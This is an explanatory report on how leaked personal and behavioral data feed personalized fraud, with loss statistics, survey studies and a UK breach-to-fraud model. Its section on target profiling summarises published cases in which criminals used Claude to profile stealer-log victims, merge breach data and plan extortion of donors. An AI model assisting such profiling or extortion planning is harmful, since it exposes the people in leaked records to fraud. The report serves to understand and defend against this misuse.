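# AI-personalized fraud from leaked behavioral data, and its victims

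## How personal data reaches a fraud attempt

In personalized fraud, the criminal builds the deception around facts about one person, such as the bank they use or a purchase they made last week. This used to take patience and some research. Now criminals can buy large collections of stolen personal records, and language models (the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) can turn a record into a fluent message within seconds. Europol, the EU police agency, reports in its 2025 cybercrime review, *Steal, deal and repeat*, that language models are making this deception more effective by tailoring the communication with victims. This is an informed opinion about a trend, based mainly on police cases and interviews with experts, and Europol does not estimate the size of the effect.

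### Personal records and how they get out

Some personal data are fixed identifiers, such as a name, date of birth or national ID number. Behavioral data are records of what a person does, including purchases, browsing, app use, location and contacts. For example, anyone who reads a pharmacy's history of a customer's repeat orders can guess at the customer's health.

A data breach exposes an organization's records to people who have no right to see them, as when an intruder copies a hotel chain's booking database. Other records leak from the victim's own computer. Someone who installs a pirated game may also install malware that collects saved passwords and sends them to a criminal in a file called a stealer log. The log lists the person's logins and the sites they use, so it holds behavioral data as well as passwords. Such malware also copies details of the device and session cookies, the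 small files that keep a user logged in. Europol explains that a criminal can use these to imitate the victim's computer and get past some security checks. Microsoft found one such program, Lumma, on more than 394,000 Windows computers.

Data can also change hands legally. A data broker is a company that collects and sells personal data about people who are not its customers; it might sell advertisers a list of households that have been looking at hearing aids. (Europol uses the same term for criminals who sell breached data, which is a different business.)

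### Identity theft, scams and phishing

Identity theft is the use of someone's personal or account data without their consent, for example to open a phone contract in their name. A scam is fraud in which the criminal deceives the victim into sending money or giving access. The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says* (2026) describes a victim who was at work when a fake sheriff's sergeant phoned her. The caller said she had missed a jury trial and faced two arrest warrants. She withdrew cash and fed it into a bitcoin machine before she realized what had happened.

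Phishing is the use of deceptive messages meant to make the recipient click, log in, reply or pay. An example is a text about an unpaid parcel fee sent to a million phone numbers. A spear phishing message is written for one recipient and uses facts about that person. For example, an email might give a hotel guest the correct dates of their stay and ask them to confirm a card number. Either kind of phishing can lead to identity theft or a scam, depending on what the recipient gives away.

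### The chain in five links

The hotel example shows the whole path from a record to a loss.

1. Data leaks. An intruder copies the hotel chain's bookings and sells the file.
2. A criminal chooses a target. The buyer sorts the file and picks out guests with an expensive stay coming up.
3. Someone writes a message. The buyer, or a language model on the buyer's instructions, drafts an email in the hotel's name.
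4. The person responds. The guest opens the link, or writes back with a question.
5. Money moves. The guest pays a "deposit" into the criminal's account.

The later steps in this process match the usual official account of a scam. *Consumer Protection* (Bagdoyan, 2026), testimony to Congress from the Government Accountability Office, its audit agency, describes a scammer who contacts the victim, engages them with a story and then requests a payment. The leak and the choice of target happen earlier, out of the victim's sight.

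Phishing is the main way that password-stealing malware spreads, so a person who responds to one phishing message may supply the data for the next. According to a passage of Europol's 2026 assessment quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, criminals also sell stolen data after using it, and other criminals then target the same people.

Plenty of fraud skips the early links. A caller who dials numbers at random needs no leaked record, and neither does a fake investment club that advertises on social media and waits for people to join. This affects every national figure below, because neither of the two main US counts separates out fraud that used leaked data.

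### Two uses for stolen data

Identity theft and scams use different parts of a leaked record. A criminal needs credentials or identifiers, such as passwords, card numbers and dates of birth, to get into an account or charge a card. A scam instead depends on a story the victim will believe. According to Europol, details such as age, interests and location help fraudsters profile their targets and make these stories more credible.

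A login page accepts or rejects a password, so a purchase history doesn't help a criminal get past it. A person on the phone has no such test, and may well take the caller's knowledge of last Tuesday's purchase as proof that the call is genuine. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2026), which enforces consumer protection law, reports that some of the costliest impersonation scams begin with a fake security alert, often in a bank's name, after which victims move their money to "protect" it. A criminal who knows which bank the victim uses can make that alert more convincing.

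A stolen password or card number becomes worthless once the customer changes the password or cancels the card. A customer can't change the fact that they stayed at a certain hotel in May, so a stolen record of that stay can remain useful to a fraudster.

In practice the two crimes overlap, because criminals pose as a bank's support staff to get the login they need to take over an account. Account takeovers cost victims $359.7 million in 2025, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which summarizes reports to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). Reported losses were $185.8 million for identity theft and $8.6 billion for investment fraud, in which victims send the money themselves. The gap is probably somewhat smaller than these figures suggest, because the FBI gives each complaint a single crime type and some identity theft may be counted under another heading.

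### How much money people report losing

Americans reported $15.9 billion in fraud losses for 2025, in 3 million reports, according to the FTC's *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026). They reported a little over $12 billion for 2024. Reported losses have risen nearly 430% since 2020, mostly because many more people now report losing $100,000 or more. Investment scams make up about half of the total. Some of the rise may come from people being more willing to report fraud, which consumer advocates say they have noticed.

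The FBI counted 1,008,597 complaints and $20.9 billion in losses for the same year. Its total is larger partly because it covers all internet crime, including ransomware and thefts from companies. Of those losses, $17.7 billion came from what the FBI calls cyber-enabled fraud. The FBI and FTC figures should not be added together because the FTC's database includes reports from the FBI's complaint center.

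Neither figure is a count of scams. The US government has no common definition of a scam and no single estimate of the losses. Bagdoyan describes a rough sorting process in which people who complain to the FBI say what happened in their own words, and analysts then assign the crime type. When the Government Accountability Office asked for a scam total for 2023, the FBI estimated about 589,000 complaints and $10.55 billion in losses. The auditors wanted the agencies to produce one national figure together that allowed for unreported cases. The FBI declined, saying this would divert resources from law enforcement.

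### What the FBI's AI figure counts

In its 2025 report the FBI gave artificial intelligence a section of its own for the first time. It tagged 22,364 complaints as AI-related, with losses of about $893 million. That is 2.2% of all complaints and 4.3% of all losses. The shares differ a good deal between types of crime, as these calculations from the FBI's counts show:

| Crime type | Complaints | Tagged AI-related | Share of complaints | Share of losses |
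|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,008,597 | 22,364 | 2.2% | 4.3% |
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | 4,356 | 6.0% | 7.3% |
| Romance and confidence fraud | 23,159 | 626 | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| Identity theft | 31,675 | 460 | 1.5% | 0.9% |
| Business email compromise (fake payment requests, mostly to firms) | 24,768 | 135 | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Phishing and spoofing | 191,561 | 803 | 0.4% | 4.8% |

The shares for single types may run low, because the types the FBI lists add up to only about 13,500 of the tagged complaints.

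The FBI applies the tag to complaints in which the information reported "contains a reference to artificial intelligence", so it can miss fraud that used AI without the victim suspecting it. A well-written email, for example, doesn't show whether a person or a language model wrote it. Phishing seems the most obvious criminal use for a language model, yet only 0.4% of phishing complaints carry the tag. Either few phishing messages come from models or few recipients can tell, and the complaint data are not enough to determine which.

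Of the more than $8 billion lost to investment scams, $632 million was tagged as involving AI. From this gap, the FBI concludes that many victims do not realize how far AI may be involved. The conclusion is plausible, but the gap does not establish it, since it would also appear if most investment scams used no AI.

The tag can also include fraud that didn't use AI. A victim may wrongly guess that a caller's voice was cloned. Companies also use AI as a sales pitch, and the FTC has taken action against some that falsely claimed their AI products would earn buyers money. A complaint about such a scheme would mention AI even if people had written all the marketing. The 2% and 4% are therefore the shares of complaints and losses in which somebody mentioned AI. The actual share of fraud that uses AI could be higher or lower, and the figures don't show whether the criminal had leaked data on the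 victim.

### Underreporting

Most fraud victims never complain to an official body. In FTC surveys of mass-market fraud, 4.8% of victims said they had complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private organization that takes complaints about businesses. In 2015, the US Justice Department estimated that 15% of fraud victims report to law enforcement. The two rates aren't directly comparable because they cover different groups of victims and different places to complain.

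A more direct method compares lists of known victims with lists of complaints. The FTC's yearly report on older consumers (2025) describes a study that did this for nine of the agency's own cases. In cases where the average loss was under $1,000, 2.0% of victims had complained, compared with 6.7% where it was higher. None of the nine cases had an average loss of $10,000 or more.

For 2024, people reported $154 million in fraud losses of under $1,000 each and $12.6 billion in larger ones. The FTC's upper estimate of total losses, $195.9 billion, assumes that people reported 2.0% of the money lost in small frauds and 6.7% of the money lost in larger ones. But losses of $10,000 or more make up 93% of all the money reported, and nobody knows how often people report losses of that size. If every one of those victims had reported, the total would be only $31.3 billion. The true cost of fraud in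 the United States is therefore uncertain by a factor of about six, nearly all of it because the reporting rate for very large losses is unknown.

Estimates from outside government have the same weakness. The Consumer Federation of America's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) estimates the total cost for 2025 at $148.2 billion, about seven times the FBI's total, and the cost of AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion. The AI figure is the FBI's $893 million multiplied by the same factor of about seven, so it adjusts for unreported fraud but not for the problems with the FBI's AI tag.

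### Which links researchers have measured

Complaints and surveys cover the last step, when money moves, with the gaps just described. Breach reports and infected computers provide countable evidence of the leaks at the start. To study the steps in between, researchers have sent people test messages and recorded the click rate, the share of recipients who open the link, which measures a first response but not financial loss. Others have compared fraud among people more and less exposed to breaches, without observing the messages that connect the leak to the harm. How fraudsters choose their targets is the least measured step. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from police work, and Europol cautions that much of the data trade takes place in closed channels it cannot see.

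No known study follows a single leaked data set through AI-written messages to the money victims lost. The evidence for each step comes from separate studies of different people, so any estimate for the whole process is an inference.

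## How criminals turn stolen records into target profiles

Most of the public evidence on how criminals choose their targets comes from US prosecutors and AI companies. Prosecutors have brought cases against marketing companies that sold names to mail fraudsters, and have quoted the companies' internal emails. AI companies can see what people ask their models to do, and Anthropic has published several cases in which criminals used its Claude models to work through stolen data.

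### What breaches, stealer logs and brokers yield

A breach gives the intruder the records one organization kept on its customers. These records often cover many people, but only one part of each person's life. An airline's database, for example, contains its passengers' flights but not their pharmacy orders.

Once inside a network, intruders typically go straight to the databases to look for customer data, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). One loosely connected group reached airline systems that held tens of millions of passenger records and took more than a terabyte from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records. A breach at a software supplier can reach further, because the supplier stores data for the companies that use its product. In one case, intruders took data belonging to roughly 200 of these companies, whose customers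 may never have heard of the supplier.

A stealer log comes from a single computer but shows much of what the computer's owner does online. One log could show that the owner uses a certain bank, plays a certain game every evening and has an account on a dating site. To learn the same from company databases, a criminal would have to breach the bank, the game company and the dating site.

Marketing brokers hold purchase histories from many sellers. KBM Group, a US marketing company, ran a database to which its clients supplied records of their dealings with consumers. KBM's computer models used the combined records to find people likely to respond to any one client's mailings. The database covered more than 100 million American households and served at least 2,500 clients at any given time, according to the criminal charge against the company, *United States of America v. KBM Group, LLC* (U.S.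 Department of Justice, 2021).

Someone who buys a broker's list gets the names and addresses of people judged likely to answer. The broker keeps the purchase records behind that judgment.

### Joining records on an email address or phone number

Joining means finding and combining the rows in different files that belong to the same person. Names work badly for this because many people have the same one. Email addresses and mobile numbers work much better, since most people give the same ones to every shop, hotel and bank for years.

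Suppose a hotel's leaked bookings contain an email address and the dates of a stay, and a telecom company's leaked customer file lists the same email address with a home address and a bank account number. A criminal who matches the two records by email address can learn when the person will be traveling, where they live and which bank they use.

The resulting profile can be wrong. Phone companies reassign old numbers, couples share email accounts, and one file may be five years older than the other. A wrong detail could make the recipient suspicious, but a criminal who contacts thousands of people can tolerate some failures.

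Anthropic's 2026 report describes a French-speaking operator who merged several French breach data sets into a searchable service. Anthropic suspects that this person is an affiliate of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective known for stealing large data sets and demanding payment not to publish them. One of the data sets held about 400,000 records from a telecom or internet provider, including the codes that identify a customer's bank account and bank, so anyone who looked up a customer would know which bank to impersonate. The platform also included a shop for stolen payment cards, where buyers could see each cardholder's personal details and a map of victims' addresses.

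The operator used AI to continue developing the card shop, and the group got some of its AI access by stealing a victim's key. Here the AI helped write the software around the data, which is different from reading the records and judging the people in them. Anthropic does not report how many people used the search service or how much money it made.

Another French-speaking person, with no known connection to this group, used Claude to build a larger search tool alone in 2026. The tool held tens of millions of rows, including national health identifiers and data from breaches of the justice system. It converted phone numbers and identity numbers to a common format, matched records across breach files and ranked the results. The person had a political motive and published dark web pages where visitors could search by name for people linked to a particular political movement. The same method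 would work for other purposes.

The closest documented case of combining behavioral records to pick targets comes from espionage. A Russian-speaking actor, whose methods Anthropic considers consistent with Russian state espionage, compromised at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels. The actor combined guest information from the hotels' management systems with data from guests' devices to focus on people of interest, mainly those associated with Ukraine, such as officials and drone makers. A fraudster with the same data could look for guests in the most expensive rooms.

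### Choosing whom to approach

A profile helps a criminal decide who is worth approaching and what story to tell them. An account balance shows whether the person has money to lose, and a recent booking or transfer suggests the story. Mail fraudsters found it most useful to know whether a person tended to answer letters like theirs, and several American companies sold them that information.

The letters promised a cash prize or a psychic's help for a fee, which was $20 in two examples prosecutors quoted in the KBM case. Senders have to pay for printing and postage, so a list of people likely to reply is worth buying. Epsilon, one of the largest marketing companies in the world, used past transactions and a database of 100 million households to predict new "responsive buyers". Staff in one of its units sold these predictions to fraudsters, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Epsilon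 Senior Executive and Sales Manager Both Sentenced for Selling Data*.

Three companies faced criminal charges for this kind of trade:

| Company | Period | What it supplied to fraudsters | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon | 2008–2017 | Data on more than 30 million consumers | Agreed in 2021 to pay $150 million; two former employees sentenced in 2024 to 10 and 4 years in prison |
| KBM | 2012–2018 | Data on millions of consumers | Agreed to pay $33.5 million to victims and a further $8.5 million |
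| Macromark | 2005–2016 | Lists of potential victims, with losses of at least $9.5 million | Pleaded guilty in 2020 |

In its agreement, Epsilon admitted that its employees knew some of these clients were engaged in fraud, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Marketing Company Agrees to Pay $150 Million for Facilitating Elder Fraud Schemes*. The KBM payment figures come from the department's *United States v. KBM Group, LLC*. Both companies settled through deferred prosecution agreements, in which prosecutors hold off on trying the case while the company meets certain conditions.

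The data Epsilon sold came partly from legitimate clients, including charities, and partly from other fraudsters. Someone who gave to a charity by post could therefore end up on a list for a fake sweepstakes without doing anything careless. KBM's deceptive clients gave it records of their dealings with consumers, which prosecutors alleged improved its models' ability to find new people for both honest and dishonest mailers. As a result, a person who paid one fake psychic $20 could be easier for another to find.

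Epsilon's staff sold nearly 100 lists to one client, who used them to defraud more than 218,000 people of more than $23.7 million. The average loss was about $109, but the results were worst for people who kept answering. The scheme defrauded more than 12,000 people over 20 times each, a pattern Epsilon could see in its own data.

KBM's employees also had a fair idea of what they were selling. After reading one client's sample letters, a general manager replied, "Who responds to this stuff?? Obviously we have those people." When KBM's finance department found online complaints calling another client a scam, the general manager and a vice president persuaded the department to approve the client anyway. KBM then licensed more than 100,000 names to that client.

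Macromark, a list broker, arranged for fraudulent mailers to get names and to sell the names of their own victims to other mailers. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Macromark, Inc*, prosecutors alleged that the mailers could not have run their schemes without such lists. The company admitted to the losses in the table when it pleaded guilty, according to the Department's *List Brokerage Firm Pleads Guilty To Facilitating Elder Fraud Schemes*. The mailers kept paying for the lists, which suggests the lists were valuable. Measuring how much the selection of names mattered would require a comparison with the same letters sent to random households, which a criminal case doesn't need.

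These schemes personalized almost nothing except the choice of recipient. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, a former Macromark executive admitted that clients sent thousands of people the same letter, made to look personal. One KBM client's letter had a blank for the recipient's first name and offered everybody the same lucky bracelet. At $20 a reply, nobody could afford to write to each person individually. Language models remove most of that cost, so a criminal can now choose recipients carefully and also tailor a letter to each one.

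### Profiling with a language model

The most direct evidence of criminals using AI at this step is a case in Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025). A member of a Russian-speaking hacking forum connected Claude to a collection of stealer logs and showed other members the results. The connection used the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to link language models to outside data and software.

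Claude first helped sort the websites in each log into categories, such as social media, games and "dark" sites. The system then counted how often the victim had visited each site and turned the counts into a ranked list of interests. From these it built a behavioral profile of the victim. It also checked the victim's browser use for security weaknesses.

An ordinary program could have counted the visits and produced the ranking without AI. A language model helps more with sorting sites into categories, because it can correctly place a small local bank or an obscure gaming forum that nobody listed in advance. It can also summarize a profile in a sentence or two that a scammer could use. But a site visit is weak evidence of what somebody wants or owns. A person may visit a debt advice site for a relative, and a shared family computer mixes several people's habits into one log.

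Anthropic concludes that such systems allow more sophisticated targeting in later attacks. That seems likely, but Anthropic observed only the profiling. It doesn't connect these profiles to any message or loss, and it doesn't report how many logs the person processed.

In a second case from 2025, a criminal went further toward using stolen data against individuals. The criminal used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in an extortion campaign that may have affected at least 17 organizations, including healthcare providers and religious institutions. The criminal stole their files and threatened to publish them. Claude analyzed the stolen financial records to suggest how much to demand, and the ransom demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in bitcoin.

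Claude also drew up plans, labeled "profit plans" in the criminal's files, with several ways to make money from each victim. Anthropic published a simulated version of one, for an organization whose stolen data include donors' contact details and giving history. One option is to pick out the major donors and threaten each of them with disclosure of their donations. The criminal could therefore use the giving history both to find people with money and to threaten them. Anthropic does not report that the criminal ever contacted a donor, so this is evidence of planning only.

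These cases show that criminals use language models to profile victims from stolen data, but they are poor evidence of how often it happens. Anthropic describes the cases in its 2026 report as the most notable and novel it found, and says that they are not typical misuse. It can also see only what people do with its own models. A criminal can download an open-weight model and run it privately, leaving no trace with any AI company. Neither of Anthropic's reports settles whether the practice is far more common than the published cases suggest or limited to a few forum members showing off.

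In the hacking operations that Anthropic reviewed in 2026, people still largely selected the targets and decided how to make money from what they stole. Anthropic argues that AI changes the costs of an attack. If a criminal needs less labor for each target and each target yields about as much as before, people and organizations that used to be too small to bother with become worth attacking. This reasoning is economically sound and would also apply to scams on individuals, but it is Anthropic's assessment, offered without figures on what criminals spend or earn.

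### Leaks that led to scams or extortion

In the Coinbase leak of 2025, criminals stole financial records to deceive the people in them. Coinbase is an exchange where customers buy, sell and store cryptocurrency such as bitcoin. The thieves persuaded a small group of insiders to copy data from its customer support tools, according to PYMNTS's *Coinbase Reimburses Customers Following $20 Million Extortion Attempt*. All of the support agents involved worked in India, Coinbase's chief security officer told Fortune (2025).

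Coinbase's *Notice of Data Breach*, a letter to affected customers, lists what the agents may have copied. The list includes names, addresses, phone numbers, partial Social Security and bank account numbers, and images of identity documents, as well as each customer's balance, transaction history and transfers. The data did not include passwords or the private keys that control a customer's cryptocurrency, so the thieves could not simply empty the accounts.

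The attackers needed customers to move the money themselves. Coinbase told customers that attackers seek such information to "appear credible" and persuade victims to transfer their funds. The support tools were an especially good source because the data came from the same screens a real support agent would use. Callers who had the balances could also start with the richest customers.

The thieves then also demanded $20 million from Coinbase. The company refused and put the same amount into a reward fund for information leading to an arrest and conviction. It promised to reimburse eligible customers whom the thieves had tricked into sending funds.

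*Coinbase Data Breach Leads to Social Engineering Attacks*, by the security company Arete, puts the number of affected customers at nearly 70,000 and the financial impact at between $180 million and $400 million. The financial figure is an early estimate for the whole breach, not the amount customers lost. Coinbase promised to reimburse only losses that resulted directly from the leak, and only after a review to confirm the facts. Even though it held the records, it could not assume that the leak had caused a given loss, because a customer might have fallen for a fake support call that used no stolen data.

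The evidence on travel data is more mixed. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking criminal with a history of breaking into hotel-booking and financial technology platforms. In one intrusion, this person took about 26 gigabytes of data and sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for it, either by extorting the company or by selling it on criminal forums. It is unknown whether anyone later used the records to deceive hotel guests, although a sale would have made that possible.

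In October 2026, an exposure at Amplitude, an analytics company whose software records how people use apps and websites, affected the contact information of more than 70,000 Coinbase users, with no apparent consequences so far. *Coinbase Users' Contact Details Were Exposed Through a Vendor* (Daodu, 2026) warns that scammers could use the details to impersonate Coinbase support. Contact details alone are less useful than the balances and transfers in the 2025 file. But someone with both files could match them by email address to find out which of the 2025 customers still use the exchange and how to reach them.

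## How much a data breach raises the risk of fraud

It is usually impossible to prove that a data breach caused a particular person's loss. Coinbase could not assume that its breach was the cause even for customers in the leaked file. Researchers therefore compare people whose data leaked with other people. Two large surveys from 2021 found more fraud among those whose data leaked, but it is much harder to say how much of the difference the breaches caused. Most of this evidence concerns identity theft rather than scams, and none of it separates behavioral data from other kinds.

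### What the US survey found

Every few years the US Bureau of Justice Statistics asks a large sample of Americans aged 16 or over about identity theft. Harrell and Thompson (2023) estimate in *Victims of Identity Theft, 2021* that 23.9 million people, about 9% of that age group, had been victims in the previous 12 months. For most of them, the theft involved an account they already held, such as a credit card. About 59% of victims lost money, $16.4 billion in all.

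In the survey, 24% of identity theft victims said they had learned of a breach at an organization that held their data, compared with 11% of everyone else (Harrell, 2024, *Data Breach Notifications and Identity Theft, 2021*). The share was highest, at 32%, among victims of several types of identity theft, and was 16% among people whose only problem was the misuse of a bank account.

These figures give the share of victims who had received a notice, but someone who has just opened a notice would want to know the share of notified people who are victims. In a group of 1,000 people, about 91 are victims, and 24% of those, or 22 people, have received a notice. In total, 122 of the 1,000 have received one, so 18% of notified people (22 of 122) are victims. Among the other 878 people, 69 are victims, or 8%.

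Notified people were therefore a little more than twice as likely to be victims. That doesn't mean a breach doubles the risk.

### Why the gap is not the effect of a breach

The survey did not record whether the breach notice or the fraud came first. Someone whose card was misused in March and who got an unrelated notice in September counts as a notified victim, because both events fell within the same 12 months.

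People who do more online are more exposed to both data breaches and fraud. They have accounts with more companies, so more breaches affect them, and thieves have more other ways to target them. *Grand Theft Identity* (2025) tested part of this by looking at bank branch closures, which push customers toward apps and online shopping. Identity theft rose after closures, particularly in more vulnerable communities, and so did unwanted calls and phishing attempts. If a survey only compares people notified of a breach with others, some of the difference in fraud may come from how much they do online rather than from the breach.

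People who are told their data was breached also check their accounts more closely. After a hacker took South Carolina's tax records in 2012, more than 29% of the state's residents with credit files signed up for credit monitoring within about nine months, according to *How Data Breaches Affect Consumer Credit* (Mikhed and Vogan, 2017). Someone who checks every card statement will find small frauds that others miss. Surveys count only the thefts that victims know about, so extra checking can widen the gap in reported fraud between notified people and others without any extra crime.

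One error works in the opposite direction. Many people never hear that their data leaked, or forget the letter, so the survey puts them in the comparison group. If the leak harmed them, the comparison group looks worse than a group whose data never leaked, and the measured gap is too small. The survey data can't show whether these errors together make the gap too large or too small.

### The Australian survey

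Morgan and Voce (2022), in *Data breaches and cybercrime victimisation*, partly addressed the problem by adjusting for people's habits. They used a mid-2021 survey of 14,994 computer users by the Australian Institute of Criminology, the government research body where they work. Of these users, 9.3% had received a breach notice in the previous 12 months.

The notified group had riskier habits. Among people who often used online marketplaces, dating sites, gaming platforms or sexually explicit sites, 11.7% had received a notice, compared with 6.7% of those who used them less. Among people who did things like sharing passwords or opening emails from strangers, 14.5% had received one, compared with 7.5% of others. Personal internet use was 4.1 hours a day in both the notified and unnotified groups, so what people do online seems to matter more than how long they spend online.

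Morgan and Voce used logistic regression to estimate people's chance of having been a victim of identity crime, holding constant age, gender, work, health, online habits, digital skill and other characteristics. After this adjustment, 25.6% of people notified of a data breach had been victims, compared with 19.0% of others, so the notified group's risk was 34% higher.

This is much smaller than the gap in the US survey. The adjustment may account for some of the difference, but the two surveys also measure different things. The Australian survey counts warning signs such as a debt collector's call about an unfamiliar bill, which helps explain why its victim rates are much higher than the American 9%.

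The bulletin gives the odds ratio, another way to express the gap, as 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.3 to 1.7. The 1.9 is probably a misprint, because an estimate has to lie inside its own interval and the two percentages imply a ratio of about 1.5. If the interval is correct, it is consistent with an increase in risk of about 23% to 50%.

Like the American survey, this one doesn't show whether the notice or the crime came first, because people reported both from the same past 12 months. Some may have learned of a breach only because a thief had used their data, though Morgan and Voce think this effect is small. They looked separately at signs that few people would automatically blame on a breach. Among notified people, 8.0% had unfamiliar activity on a credit card and 7.4% got calls about unknown bills, compared with 5.3% and 3.6% of others. Several rarer signs, such as finding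 that a stranger had already filed a tax return in the person's name, showed no clear difference between the groups.

The result for online scams and fraud was weaker. After adjustment, 11.5% of notified people had been victims, compared with 9.8% of others, a 17% relative difference that was only just statistically significant. Morgan and Voce suggest that personal data may help offenders choose their targets without making the deception more likely to succeed. Their survey was done before criminals could use chatbots to write for them, so it can't show whether that is still true.

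National trends are of little help in measuring the effect of a breach. Information Age's *Australia being ravaged by a cybercrime wave* reports that the share of Australians who had received a breach notice in the past year had risen from 9% to 26% by 2023, after very large breaches at the phone company Optus and the health insurer Medibank. Even if the breach caused the whole 6.6-point gap, this many extra notices would raise the national rate of identity crime by only about 1 point. Roy Morgan, which runs the fieldwork, reports a rate of 21.9% for 2024, compared with about 20% in 2021, but many things could cause a change of that size.

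### A model for the UK

Two UK government departments hired the consultancy Frontier Economics to find out whether anyone could estimate how much fraud results from data breaches nationally. Its report, *Assessing the Feasibility of Modelling the Link Between Data Breaches and Fraud* (2025), concludes that a rough model is possible. The whole model depends on the Australian study, the only one the consultants found with a usable estimate of how much a breach raises a person's risk.

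The model compares a person's chance of fraud after a breach, P(F|B), with the same person's chance without one, P(F|NB). If a breach raises the risk by a proportion L, the extra risk is:

P(F|B) − P(F|NB) = (1 + L) × P(F|NB) − P(F|NB) = L × P(F|NB)

The Australian survey supplies L, at 34%. The chance without a breach takes another step, because crime surveys give only an average for everybody. In England and Wales, 6.6% of adults were victims of fraud in the year to September 2024. The consultants estimated from reports to the UK's data protection regulator that breaches in 2023 affected 19.4 million people, or 35% of adults. The average is therefore a mixture of 35% of people at the higher risk and 65% at the ordinary one:

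6.6% = 35% × 1.34 × P(F|NB) + 65% × P(F|NB)

This gives P(F|NB) = 5.9%, so the extra risk is 34% × 5.9%, or about 2 percentage points. Of every 100 people whose data leaked, about two became fraud victims who otherwise would not have. Across 19.4 million people, that comes to a little under 400,000 extra victims in a year. The consultants put the average cost of a fraud at £1,726, including the costs of guarding against fraud and responding to it, and arrive at a total of £672 million.

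### Splitting the risk by type of data

The risk of fraud depends on the type of data stolen, so a fuller version of the model sorts breached data into three groups. Payment data include card details and online banking logins. Full identity data are detailed or sensitive records that could let a criminal pose as the person. Bulk data consist of basic details, such as names and email addresses, and passwords for services like video streaming.

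The consultants found no study of how much each type raises the risk, so they used prices on criminal markets as a stand-in, since data that sell for more are presumably more useful. They settled on $338 per record for payment data, $90 for full identity data and $6 for bulk data. They divided each price by the average price and multiplied the 34% by the result. This gives an increase in risk over 12 months of 133% for payment data, 35% for full identity data and 2% for bulk data.

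The last step spreads the increase over time. Banks and customers usually notice card misuse quickly, so the model puts 90% of the effect of payment data in the first six months and the rest in the next six. For full identity data, it splits the effect equally between the two halves of the year, then continues at the same pace for another six months, since a date of birth doesn't change. Bulk data lose their value gradually.

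| Data exposed | Share of people affected | Price per record | Added risk, months 1–6 | Months 7–12 | Months 13–18 | Share of total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment data | 18% | $338 | 119% | 13% | 0% | 63% |
| Full identity data | 24% | $90 | 18% | 18% | 18% | 33% |
| Bulk data | 58% | $6 | 1.4% | 0.9% | 0.2% | about 4% |

In the first six months after a breach, losing payment data raises the risk of fraud by 119% from a baseline of 5.9%, or by 7 percentage points. About 3.5 million people lost payment data, so this comes to roughly 250,000 extra victims. Across all data types and periods, the total is 437,000 extra victims and a cost of £755 million, about 8% of the yearly cost of fraud in the UK.

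According to the study's summary, these people became victims within 12 months of the breach, but the total also includes the third six-month period. Excluding that period lowers the total by about 50,000, which brings it close to the simpler calculation again.

### How well the assumptions hold up

The 34% increase is for identity crime, but the model applies it to all fraud. More than half of the fraud in the British crime survey is bank and credit card fraud, for which identity crime is a reasonable match. The rest includes scams, where the Australian increase was only 17%. Using 17% for all fraud cuts the simple estimate to about 200,000 victims. Separately, the statistical uncertainty in the Australian 34% figure would allow for a range of about 270,000 to 545,000 victims.

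Frontier Economics also treats the 34% as the increase in the 12 months after a notice, an increase the survey did not measure. The same study cites an estimate that companies take 194 days on average to detect a breach. Criminals may therefore have finished using the data before the victim receives the notice.

The count of 19.4 million people affected could be too high or too low. The regulator reports only broad size bands, so the consultants treated each of the 80 largest incidents as affecting 100,000 people, the minimum for that band. But anyone affected by two breaches is counted twice.

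Prices are the weakest part of the model. The figure for payment data is the average of two prices, $75 for a card with its PIN and $600 for a PayPal account. With the card price alone, payment data would be worth less than full identity data, and the top two rows in the table would switch places. The regulator's category, "economic and financial data", is also broader than the items priced. It could include salary records, which a thief can't spend.

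Most known prices are asking prices, and some sellers don't have the data they advertise. Prices also depend on how scarce the data are. Bian, Pagel and colleagues (2023) found in *Consumer Surveillance and Financial Fraud* that prices for sensitive data rose after Apple restricted app tracking, which suggests that the same record can become more expensive without becoming more useful.

The model also overstates one person's risk. The consultants add the 7 extra points to 5.9%, the ordinary chance of fraud over 12 months, and conclude that a person who loses payment data has a 13% chance of fraud within six months. The ordinary risk over six months is only about 3%, so the total should be about 10%. This doesn't affect the number of extra victims, because the 7 points are a share of a 12-month increase, but it would matter to a bank that wanted to tell customers their risk.

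The consultants call their results a starting point that needs cautious interpretation, which seems right. Their model makes it plausible that breaches cause hundreds of thousands of frauds a year in the UK, but it can't give a reliable figure, and its ranking of the types of data is even less reliable than its total.

### What the model leaves out about behavioral data

The model has no category for purchases, browsing or app use. It counts location data as full identity data, but it would most likely count a leaked list of hotel bookings as bulk data and assign it a first-year increase in risk of about 2%. The $6 price for bulk data is based on the success rate of a password attack in which criminals try leaked logins on other websites. A list of hotel stays can't be used that way, so the price is a poor guide to what a scammer could do with it.

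Such records may be worth more now than the model implies. Its prices come from studies dated 2013 to 2023 and include none for behavioral records. A buyer will pay no more for a record than it is likely to earn, minus the cost of using it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one in 500 hotel guests falls for a fake request for a $1,000 deposit, so that each booking brings in $2 on average. The record is worthless if somebody spends $3 worth of time reading the booking and writing a convincing email, but it is worth nearly $2 if a language model does the same job for a cent or two. The conclusion that such records are now worth more is an inference.

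New prices alone would not fix this, because the consultants scaled the model to keep the average increase in risk at 34%. A higher price for bulk data would move victims from one row of the table to another and leave the total almost unchanged. That total depends on a survey of Australians in mid-2021, more than a year before the release of ChatGPT. If AI has made leaked data more dangerous overall, the model can't show it without a new survey. Frontier Economics recommends one for the UK, ideally following the same people over time.

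### What large breaches cost their victims

*Estimating the Social Cost of Corporate Data Breaches* (Alkarmi, Sarabi and Liu, 2026) compares the number of identity theft victims in the United States before and after very large breaches. It combines the six federal identity theft surveys from 2008 to 2021 with a list of breaches kept by the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, a nonprofit.

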